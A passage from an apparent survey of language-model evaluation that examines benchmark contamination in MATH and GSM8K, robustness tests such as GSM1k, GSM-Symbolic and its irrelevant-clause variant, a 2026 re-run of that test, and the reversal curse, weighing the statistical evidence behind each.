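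The gains may not have been entirely shallow, since Qwen3 improved modestly on the detective stories after training on near-copies. All the models were small by current standards, and a larger one might learn more general lessons from the same material, or might memorise it more easily. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that benchmark gains mix shallow and general improvement, and that a score alone cannot distinguish the two.

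### Telling recall from solving

Recall of exact copies is easier to recognise, because reciting a solution and working one out fail under different conditions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this by training small models from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions, to the pretraining data. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with about 7 billion in Olmo 3 7B.

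Up to ten copies of the test hardly changed the score, but around 100 raised it almost to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. The models had not gained mathematical skill, because when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test. Exact copies did help Olmo 3 with new questions on MuSR, but it could already follow a story and weigh evidence to some extent. The models here were probably too small to learn any competition mathematics, so they had nothing to carry over to a new problem. Changing the numbers may therefore expose a small model that has memorized the answers but miss a larger one that has learned a method for answering that type of question.

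Contamination affected the models' probabilities well before it affected their scores. The researchers measured loss, which is how improbable a model finds the correct solution, averaged over its tokens. They fitted the usual formula for how loss falls as training compute C increases:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

E is the loss that no amount of further training would get below, estimated at 3.594 for clean data. With a single copy of the test in the data, almost all the models achieved a lower loss than that. Taken literally, this means one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited clean training would, although the estimate of E is extrapolated from five small models. Even so, a single copy did not improve the score.

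Larger models gained more from a given number of copies, but adding fresh data diluted the effect. To explain this, *The Contamination Paradox* argues that a model memorises a test if it has the capacity and if doing so noticeably reduces its training loss. Frontier models usually train on far more data than their size requires, and earlier work had found that contamination then has little or no effect. So a few copies of a probe scattered through trillions of tokens may be harmless. The same copies would be much less diluted in a small, late stage of training, which is where Olmo 3's ZebraLogic puzzles were.

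Later training can also make a contaminated model look worse while it improves. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Models previously trained on more than ten copies of the test then got worse at predicting its solutions, because they forgot what they had memorised. But fine-tuning improved predictions on problems with changed numbers in 14 of 17 conditions.

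The clearest sign of recall was sensitivity to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on ten or fewer copies.

Length makes the problem worse, because a model that recites needs every token to be right. If it has a 99% chance at each token, it will get through a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice the chance changes along the way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually follows

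loss at t = E + A × t^(−α)

where E and the other constants now describe a position in the solution, not an amount of training. The chance of completing a solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. If E is above zero, every extra token carries a lasting risk and the chance falls exponentially. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the risk shrinks as the model goes on, but too slowly, and a long enough solution still fails. If α is above 1, the risk shrinks so quickly that the model can recite solutions of any length with a roughly constant chance of success. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, so it can push a model from reliable recitation back into the fragile kind.

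This suggests an easy check, but the experiment cannot show how well it would work on a capable model. None of the models tested could solve competition mathematics problems without having trained on them, so there was no genuine solver for comparison, and the halving at low doses started from a level already close to zero. The check would probably also miss training on near-copies, since the model would not be reciting a fixed text.

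Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a grading bug can change scores. The version of a popular evaluation harness they first used marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. They helped the harness's developers fix the bug in August 2025.

### Qwen2.5 and the truncated problems

A more direct way to detect recall is to cut a question short and see whether the model can finish it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from China that many researchers used for experiments in mathematics. In one case, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the problem, which is to count the values of n for which 2 to the power of 24 is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with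 a different question.

Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Mathematical skill cannot explain these correct answers, because the missing part usually contains information that the answer depends on. The model did worse on newer problems, completing six of the 30 from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and none from the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench, a set released in May 2025. According to the survey by Spiesberger and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math's developers had used a 13-word filter, so a lot of verbatim material evidently got past it.

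The result cast doubt on several striking claims about reinforcement learning, including the idea that it teaches a model very little and mainly brings out abilities the model already has. In 2025 researchers found that Qwen2.5 improved even when rewarded at random instead of for correct answers, which seemed to support that idea. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, reports gains on MATH-500 of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. But with random rewards, Llama and the older OLMo 2 improved little or got worse, and Qwen2.5's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

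Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards were bringing out memorised answers. For a clean comparison, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five and ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

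They also explain how random rewards could strengthen a memorised answer. The training algorithm limits how much a token's probability can change in one update, here to 20% in either direction. With random rewards, the updates tend to push a probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it exceeds the upper one. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so it isn't pushed back down and on balance its probability rises. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and stays roughly the same. Random rewards therefore reinforce outputs that were already very likely, and on MATH-500 these were often the memorised answers. Some of the apparent gain came instead from the model learning to handle the chat format, which the base model had done badly with.

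Other researchers accept the contamination but doubt that it explains everything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) notes that both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 did well on logic tasks that showed no sign of contamination, and proposes that a model's existing skill at a task determines how it responds to odd rewards. Wu and colleagues say their arithmetic experiment rules out that kind of explanation, but this claim is too strong, because long sums differ from competition problems in much more than whether the model has seen them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that Wu and colleagues also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which they tentatively attribute to formatting or dormant ability. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open but warns that "benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful". Whichever explanation is right, a gain by Qwen2.5 on MATH-500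 is poor evidence that a new training method teaches mathematics.

### What a retest with new questions can miss

Asking a model to complete truncated questions detects only verbatim recall. A model trained on several rewordings of every problem might complete none of the original questions, yet much of its score could still come from that training. New questions in the same style would not reveal that training either, since training on 125 of MuSR's mysteries helped Olmo 3 just as much with the other 125.

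Most probes resemble MuSR more than MBPP. MBPP contains many different small tasks, and practising them seems to have taught Olmo 3 some programming. A probe usually repeats one narrow kind of question, because its designers want to isolate a single weakness, and their paper explains how to make more. A gain on unseen questions of that kind therefore does not prove a general repair. The control test, here HumanEval, also needs checking for contamination. Scores on HumanEval rose along with those on MBPP, but earlier researchers had found semantic duplicates of HumanEval questions in widely used training data.

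## Grade-school maths: fresh twins, changed numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. They need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). By June 2024 the top models scored over 95%, but the questions and their solutions had been on the web for about three years. Researchers checked what the scores meant by writing a new set of similar problems, then by changing the names and numbers in the original questions, and then by adding irrelevant details.

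### A twin written by hand

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Scale AI made the twin, GSM1k. Human annotators wrote every problem without help from a language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many steps. Other annotators solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. After a final quality audit, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems were left. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

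GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely. When 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem mixed in with four from GSM8K, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was perhaps slightly easier. Two old models whose training data predated GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also did about equally well on both sets. They serve as the earlier model in the excess-gain formula, but such weak models probably solved few problems in either set, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence.

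Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. (The figure was 13 in the paper's first version.) Nearly every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models, including those in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, lost little or nothing. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters.

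The strongest models may have done well because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models had learned enough arithmetic that having seen the questions no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can train on the test and still show no gap between its scores on the test and on a fresh twin.

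Like other fresh twins, GSM1k cannot detect practice on the same kind of question. Developers can openly train on the thousands of training problems that come with GSM8K, and the fine-tuning experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how much such practice can raise a score.

To find out whether memorisation explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would reproduce the text of GSM8K. For a problem that is c characters long, they calculated

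score = (1/c) × sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A score closer to zero means that the model finds the text more predictable, perhaps because it has seen it before. Models with higher scores tended to have larger gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly.

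Some models were exceptions to this pattern. The Llemma models predicted the text very well but had almost no gap. Their developers had released the training data and reported finding very few GSM8K examples in it. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although it did not predict the text especially well. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without the problems themselves. Developers can also favour a benchmark unintentionally by saving many versions of a model during training and releasing the one that scores best on it.

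Scale AI kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. A published twin is no longer useful for testing models trained afterwards, and writing another by hand means hiring annotators again.

### New names and numbers

Templates make it less work to produce new questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 GSM8K test questions and replaced the names and numbers with variables. Each variable had a range of allowed values, and the values together had to meet certain conditions, such as giving a whole-number answer. A program then produced 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all.

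One of the original questions lists 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, which together make 62 toys. The answer is 14 balls. A version made from the template requires the same reasoning but might have 80 blocks, 60 animals, 70 rings and 350 toys in total, so the answer would be 140.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it, a small model from Google, fell from 87% on the original 100 questions to 79.1%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions had leaked into training data, and more broadly that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

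*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) objected that chance could explain many of the drops. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88 of the 100 original questions right, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 93% for its underlying accuracy. Its score of 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that interval.

They also objected that the new numbers were larger. The template for the toy question can't produce the original, because it requires a total of at least 100 toys. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes in plain additions and used the results to predict its accuracy on the three operations in this question. They predicted 86.6% with numbers near the original size and 82.1% with the template's numbers. The 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For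 Llama3-8b-instruct, however, the predicted difference was less than one point. The calculation also covers only one of the 100 templates.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they view reasoning differently. They argued that a system that truly understands a simple question should solve every version of it, so variation between versions is a sign of weakness. They conceded that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues. They had also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers, which were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a four-step problem, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8, so arithmetic errors seem to explain only part of the drop.

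A larger re-run came in 2026. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open-weight models again, with a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change between the original questions and the new versions. To measure the effect of larger numbers, they gave each question a digit load:

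digit load = sum of log₁₀(n) over the whole numbers n in the question

The original toy question has a digit load of about 5.1, compared with about 8.1 for the version with 350 toys. Four of the eight changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for digit load. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Only two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, had results for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

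Their result doesn't rule out a gap in the other 12 models, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that 21 of their 25 models did better on the originals. But all the models were given the same larger numbers, so this agreement is weak evidence for leaked questions. GSM1k avoids the problem because its makers matched the size of the answers.

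### One irrelevant clause

The most widely discussed result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from a further change. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each question that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. They called the new set GSM-NoOp, for "no operation". In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double the number he picked on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of a kiwi doesn't change the count, so the answer is

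44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
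| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Neither chance nor larger numbers could produce drops of this size. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help much. One version of the prompt contained eight solved copies of the same question without the extra clause, so the model could have copied the steps. Another contained eight different questions with irrelevant clauses and solutions that ignored them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for instance by multiplying whenever a question mentions a discount.

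Some of their published examples support this better than others. One question gives the current prices of school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview plainly made a mistake by taking 10% off and answering $261.90. Another question gives the price of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, the difference for the whole purchase, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That answer is defensible, because the word "if" suggests that the donation matters.

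Pupils treat school problems in much the same way. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, describes how pupils learn the "rules of the game" and turn the numbers and keywords straight into an equation. This usually works because most school problems contain few spare numbers. Using every number is therefore a sensible default for a model trained on such problems. It is still a weakness when a real question includes irrelevant details, but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

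It would help to know how many of the NoOp questions resemble Liam's and how many resemble the one about the donated loaves. Apple released the templates and questions for other parts of the study, but not the NoOp set.

### The 2026 re-run

Sturgeon (2026), in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether newer models still had the weakness. The re-run in March 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the fixed August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was current when the Apple paper appeared.

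Because the original NoOp questions were unavailable, Sturgeon had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the three published examples as a guide. Removing malformed clauses left 945. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and the main analysis kept only the 117 that GPT-5.5 labelled irrelevant. These included a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase, and the fact that four of the boys in another question were siblings of some of the girls. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause in which referees later changed three of a player's baskets from 3-pointers to 2-pointers, which would change the score.

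On the full set of 945 questions, the drop was almost the same as in the original study, where GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1% (the post gives 63.0%). On the 117 audited questions, all three models scored within 2 points of their results without the extra clause, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The GPT-4o result is the most useful because the old snapshot also passed the audited questions. If Sturgeon had tested only the two Claude models, their good scores would have looked like progress since 2024. OpenAI froze the GPT-4o snapshot before Apple published the NoOp test, so neither contamination by the test nor a targeted fix could have helped it. The simplest explanation is that part of the gap reported in 2024 came from questions with more than one reasonable answer, rather than from a weakness that developers later repaired.

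The unaudited questions show no sign of a repair either, since the newer models' scores still fell on them in 2026. On the audited questions, the old model had no measurable gap to close. The post's data therefore do not show the change it claims, that the Apple paper's findings were valid for the models of 2024 but "no longer describe the current frontier".

Running an old model again is an easy, inexpensive check on almost any claim that a gap has closed. The company must have kept the old version available, and both models need the same questions, prompts and scoring. Sturgeon used the same eight worked examples for all the models and took the last number in each response as the answer, as the Apple team had done. This scoring rule is harsh on ambiguous questions, because a model that answered 190 and then added that the total would be 185 without the small kiwis would get no credit.

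### Who decides what is irrelevant

The audit left only 117 questions. If a model answers 95% of them correctly, the usual margin of error is about 4 points in either direction. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula makes error bars too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, so the real margin is probably wider. A test of this size can rule out a drop of 30 points, which would mean about 35 extra mistakes, but not a drop of 3 or 4 points.

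The two auditors also disagreed a good deal. Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 kept 12%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means perfect agreement. The low value here is less of a problem because Opus kept three times as many clauses as GPT-5.5, and with these percentages the highest possible kappa is about 0.40. If the reported figure refers to the decision to keep or reject, Opus also kept roughly 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the auditors mostly differed in how strict they were. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept, which would be about 340 questions, so the result does not depend on GPT-5.5's strictness or on having only 117 questions.

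A more serious problem is that language models decided which questions counted. If GPT-5.5 shares the weakness and tends to use any number in a question, it will call clauses with irrelevant numbers ambiguous, and the audit will remove the questions that expose the weakness. Some of the rejected clauses suggest that this happened. One said that the items had been on sale for €12 each last month, and another said that the same bags had held 8 kilograms last season. If a question asks about today's prices or this season's bags, a model that uses those details has made a mistake, because they are as irrelevant as last year's prices were to what Liam should pay now.

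The results on the audited questions are therefore good evidence that an extra clause does not by itself make these models fail. They are much weaker evidence for the post's further claim that the whole drop came from models making "a reasonable judgement". If GPT-4o lost about 32 points across the 945 questions, it made around 300 extra mistakes, nearly all on the 828 questions that the audit removed. Nobody has tested with people how many of those mistakes a sensible reader would also make.

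The original scores also suggest that ambiguity explains only part of the drop. Gemma2-9b-it lost 57 points on the NoOp questions, GPT-4o lost 32 and o1-preview lost 15, although all three were given the same questions. Stronger models may be better at guessing a question's intended meaning, which would account for some of the difference. But small models probably also made plain errors, and the re-run included none of the small models from 2024.

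People could settle much of this by solving the 945 questions without seeing the expected answers. A question would count as fair if nearly everyone ignored the added clause. Li and colleagues similarly used human raters to screen their car wash scenarios. When Islam and colleagues checked their own benchmarks, experts reviewed only a random sample and the questions that at least one of two strong models had answered wrongly, because faulty answer keys tend to turn up among those questions. Each problem took about 24 minutes, but those were finance and machine learning problems, and a question about kiwis would take far less time. Sturgeon published the audited set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so others can check the labels.

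### Other tests with irrelevant details

In a later study, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt the NoOp questions with human checks and still found that Llama-3.3-70B failed on many of them. They also wrote a control set in which the added clauses had the same length and the same numbers but more neutral content. This helps separate the effect of a misleading clause from the effect of a longer question with more numbers.

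Qu and Gomes then looked for the cause inside the model, which processes text in 80 layers. They copied the model's internal state from one version of a question into another, one layer at a time, and recorded when this changed the outcome. On ordinary problems, the model seemed to choose which operations to perform between layers 22 and 36 and fill in the numbers later. The irrelevant clause disrupted the choice of operations. Strengthening certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, corrected 51% of the failures.

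This makes it less likely that the failures are just arithmetic slips. It doesn't show that the failures are unreasonable, because a model that sensibly took the clause to be relevant would also plan an extra operation. The human checks are better evidence on that point, but the study's three models, Llama and two smaller ones, all date from 2024.

Another way to avoid the dispute is to build problems in which the added material cannot affect the correct answer. For *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues started with a diagram of the quantities in a problem and the operations that connect them. They fixed the path from the given numbers to the answer, added quantities off that path, and only then turned the diagram into words. The additions still led models sometimes to choose the wrong path and sometimes to make more arithmetic errors.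 This is some of the best evidence that irrelevant details caused real mistakes, at least in the models of that time, though the generated wording may be less natural than a school book question.

Results for stronger models are mixed. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of problems in Bangla for grades 6 to 8, includes versions with one to four irrelevant details, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 changed their reasoning to use them. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which rewords high-school problems without adding anything, small models lost 9 to 11% while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed fairly stable. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond school mathematics, adding random documents, unrelated chat histories and deliberately misleading passages to 11 sets of tasks. Performance fell by up to 80%, even in leading models. Used as a control test, these tasks suggest that models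 still could not reliably ignore irrelevant material in early 2026. But a misleading passage can also give a model good reason to change its answer, so the tasks need the same audit as the kiwi question.

Future scores on NoOp-style questions will be harder to interpret, because developers now know how to train for them. Yang and colleagues found that training on problems with strong distractors improved results on such problems, including kinds that the training had not covered. Apple's web page for *GSM-Symbolic* describes AbstRaL, a training method the company presented in June 2025 for models that do worse when numbers change or distracting clauses are added. A model trained this way might ignore every added clause, including one that matters. Testers could detect this by pairing each question with a version in which the added detail does change the answer, much as the gift-card errand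 exposed models that always said "drive".

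## Facts learned in one order: the reversal test

Unlike a school word problem, which contains everything needed to answer it, the reversal test requires a model to recall facts from its training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. A person who reads that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", but language models that had learned such facts in one order mostly failed.

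The paper's two best-known experiments are easy to confuse. The paper uses invented people to test a way of training, and real celebrities to test what a finished model has learned.

### Invented people and real celebrities

For the first experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to make up names and descriptions, then paired them at random. Thirty facts always had the name first (Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"), and thirty always had the description first (the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne), each in 30 wordings. Thirty more appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then questioned it using new wordings.

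After training with the description first, the largest GPT-3 named the person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. That comparison is slightly unfair, because reproducing a description exactly is harder than reproducing a name. The other half of the experiment, where training put the name first, allows a fairer comparison. Given the description, the model produced the right name 0.0% of the time, while picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored 3.3%. It also gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

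Berglund and colleagues tried other model sizes and training settings, models from another family, a question-and-answer format and a set of 40,000 sentences, and none of them helped. Yet when the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3 reversed at least 96% of the facts. The model could evidently use the sentence in its prompt but could not retrieve the fact from its parameters. The paper suggests that the failure occurs because training that makes B more likely after A changes what the model has stored about A, without rewarding the ability to get from B to A later.

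In the second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it gave the celebrity's name for 33%. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

The two percentages cover different sets of pairs. The researchers asked for the child only where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so on those pairs the gap is between 100% and 33%. Choosing pairs this way somewhat favours the forward direction, but GPT-4 got ten tries at each child and needed only one correct answer, which favoured the reverse direction.

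Other things could have lowered the reverse score. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and the prompt included an example of the assistant saying it did not know. Many parents also share their names with other people. Llama-1 models without chat training showed a similar gap, so caution about privacy cannot be the whole explanation. Berglund and colleagues suspect that web pages rarely mention the parent before the celebrity, but they could not check GPT-4's training data and called their conclusions from this experiment tentative.

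### Word order or inverse relations

Asking for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son instead of Tom Cruise's mother reverses the order of the names and also replaces one relation with its inverse. A model might fail because of the order, or because it has not learned that if a woman is a man's mother, he is her son. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed questions that separate these two explanations. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic text about families, so they knew exactly what the training text contained.

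For the test families, the text contained sentences such as "A is the father of B" but never their inverses. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the order, with A in the question and B as the answer. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the stated relation but reverses the order. In the best settings, the models got more than 95% of the inverse questions right when the order matched, but at most around 50% of the reversed questions, even though the text had stated those facts outright.

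If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A, so friendship has no inverse word to learn, but accuracy still dropped when the order changed. For people's jobs, the training text used both orders, and the gap almost disappeared.

This is good evidence that word order causes the failure, at least in small models trained on sentences made from templates. Zhu and colleagues did not run the forward and reverse comparison on a model trained on ordinary text. The result for jobs also isn't evidence that a model has learned to reverse facts, because the training text already contained the second order.

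### How the two experiments age

Berglund and colleagues illustrate the order they think is rare in training data with the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". Any later model trained on the paper has therefore been trained on a semantic duplicate of the paper's best-known test question, in the missing order and with the answer. More duplicates have followed. A 2024 paper on a proposed repair takes a sentence about Cruise's birth as its example and prints it backwards, with the mother first. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), reprints the original pair of questions. Zero To Mastery includes the question in its online course, in an *Exercise* on the reversal curse. It tells students that newer models probably answer the question correctly and directs them to the models' training cut-off dates for the reason.

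A correct answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is now almost worthless as evidence. The other celebrity pairs lose their value more slowly, since the paper's text mentions only a few of the 1,573. But ordinary web pages may state any of the pairs in either order, and larger training sets contain more such pages. The celebrity score can therefore rise to 100% even if the training method is no better at reversing facts than it was in 2023.

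New invented facts avoid this problem. A model cannot have read about a newly invented composer, and the researcher decides the order in which it sees the facts. Berglund and colleagues released code that generates new sets. The original invented people, however, have been public since 2023, and other studies reuse them, including *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). A leak would still be fairly easy to notice, since a model that had already read about Uriah Hawthorne could answer some of the questions before fine-tuning.

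The design also has drawbacks. The tester must be able to fine-tune the model, which companies do not always allow for their best models. A model may also learn differently from fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences than from pretraining on trillions of tokens. The result describes how a model learns facts it has seen in only one order, which may matter little to users if most facts they ask about appear in both orders in the training data.

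### Newer models on real facts

Nobody appears to have published a re-test of the original celebrity pairs in both directions on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) rebuilt the set with all of each parent's children, but only to collect questions that models tend to get wrong, for a study of whether models retract their answers. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) asked for the children of named parents, but tested only small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B.

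The closest substitute uses facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, asking about each one in both directions. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. With thinking switched off, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions about its stored facts and 74% of the reverse ones. Switching thinking on narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

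The 9-point gap is far smaller than GPT-4's in 2023, but the two are not comparable. Wikipedia's facts are more prominent than the names of celebrities' parents, and many must appear on the web in both orders. The pipeline that wrote the questions also discarded every fact whose reverse question could have several answers. GPT-4's score on the new questions would show how much of the difference comes from the questions, but GPT-4 was not among the 13 models.

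When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. An earlier experiment suggests another explanation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open models on the invented celebrities and asked the questions with and without four answer options. The table shows the range of scores across the models for naming a celebrity from the description.

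| Order in training | Without options | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

When training put the name before the description, adding answer options raised the score from almost nothing to about 70%, but when the description came first, options lowered it from about 90% to roughly chance. When asked to write down a relevant fact before answering, the models usually started with one of the names in the options and recalled a description for it. This works only if training put the name first. In one example where it hadn't, the model wrote that a different person had composed "Abyssal Melodies".

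So a model can answer a multiple-choice reverse question without any link from the description to the name, by checking each candidate in the order it learned. Thinking might work the same way. A model trying to identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer could list film stars and recall each one's mother until a name matched. Calderon and colleagues favour the view that thinking helps the model find the fact directly, because it recovered 40 to 65% of stored facts that the model had missed and far fewer of those it had not stored. But searching forwards also requires a stored fact, so this evidence fits both explanations. The difference would matter to a user mainly for obscure facts, where the model has no short list of candidates, such as film stars, to search.

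### Repairs that supply the missing order

Researchers have proposed several methods for training models to reverse facts. What we can conclude from a method's success depends on what it adds to the training data.

The most direct fix is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reversed the order of the words but kept names intact, so the sentence about Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "born was Cruise". Keeping names intact matters because a model that learns "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" has trouble producing the name the right way round. In another version, they cut the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed their order.

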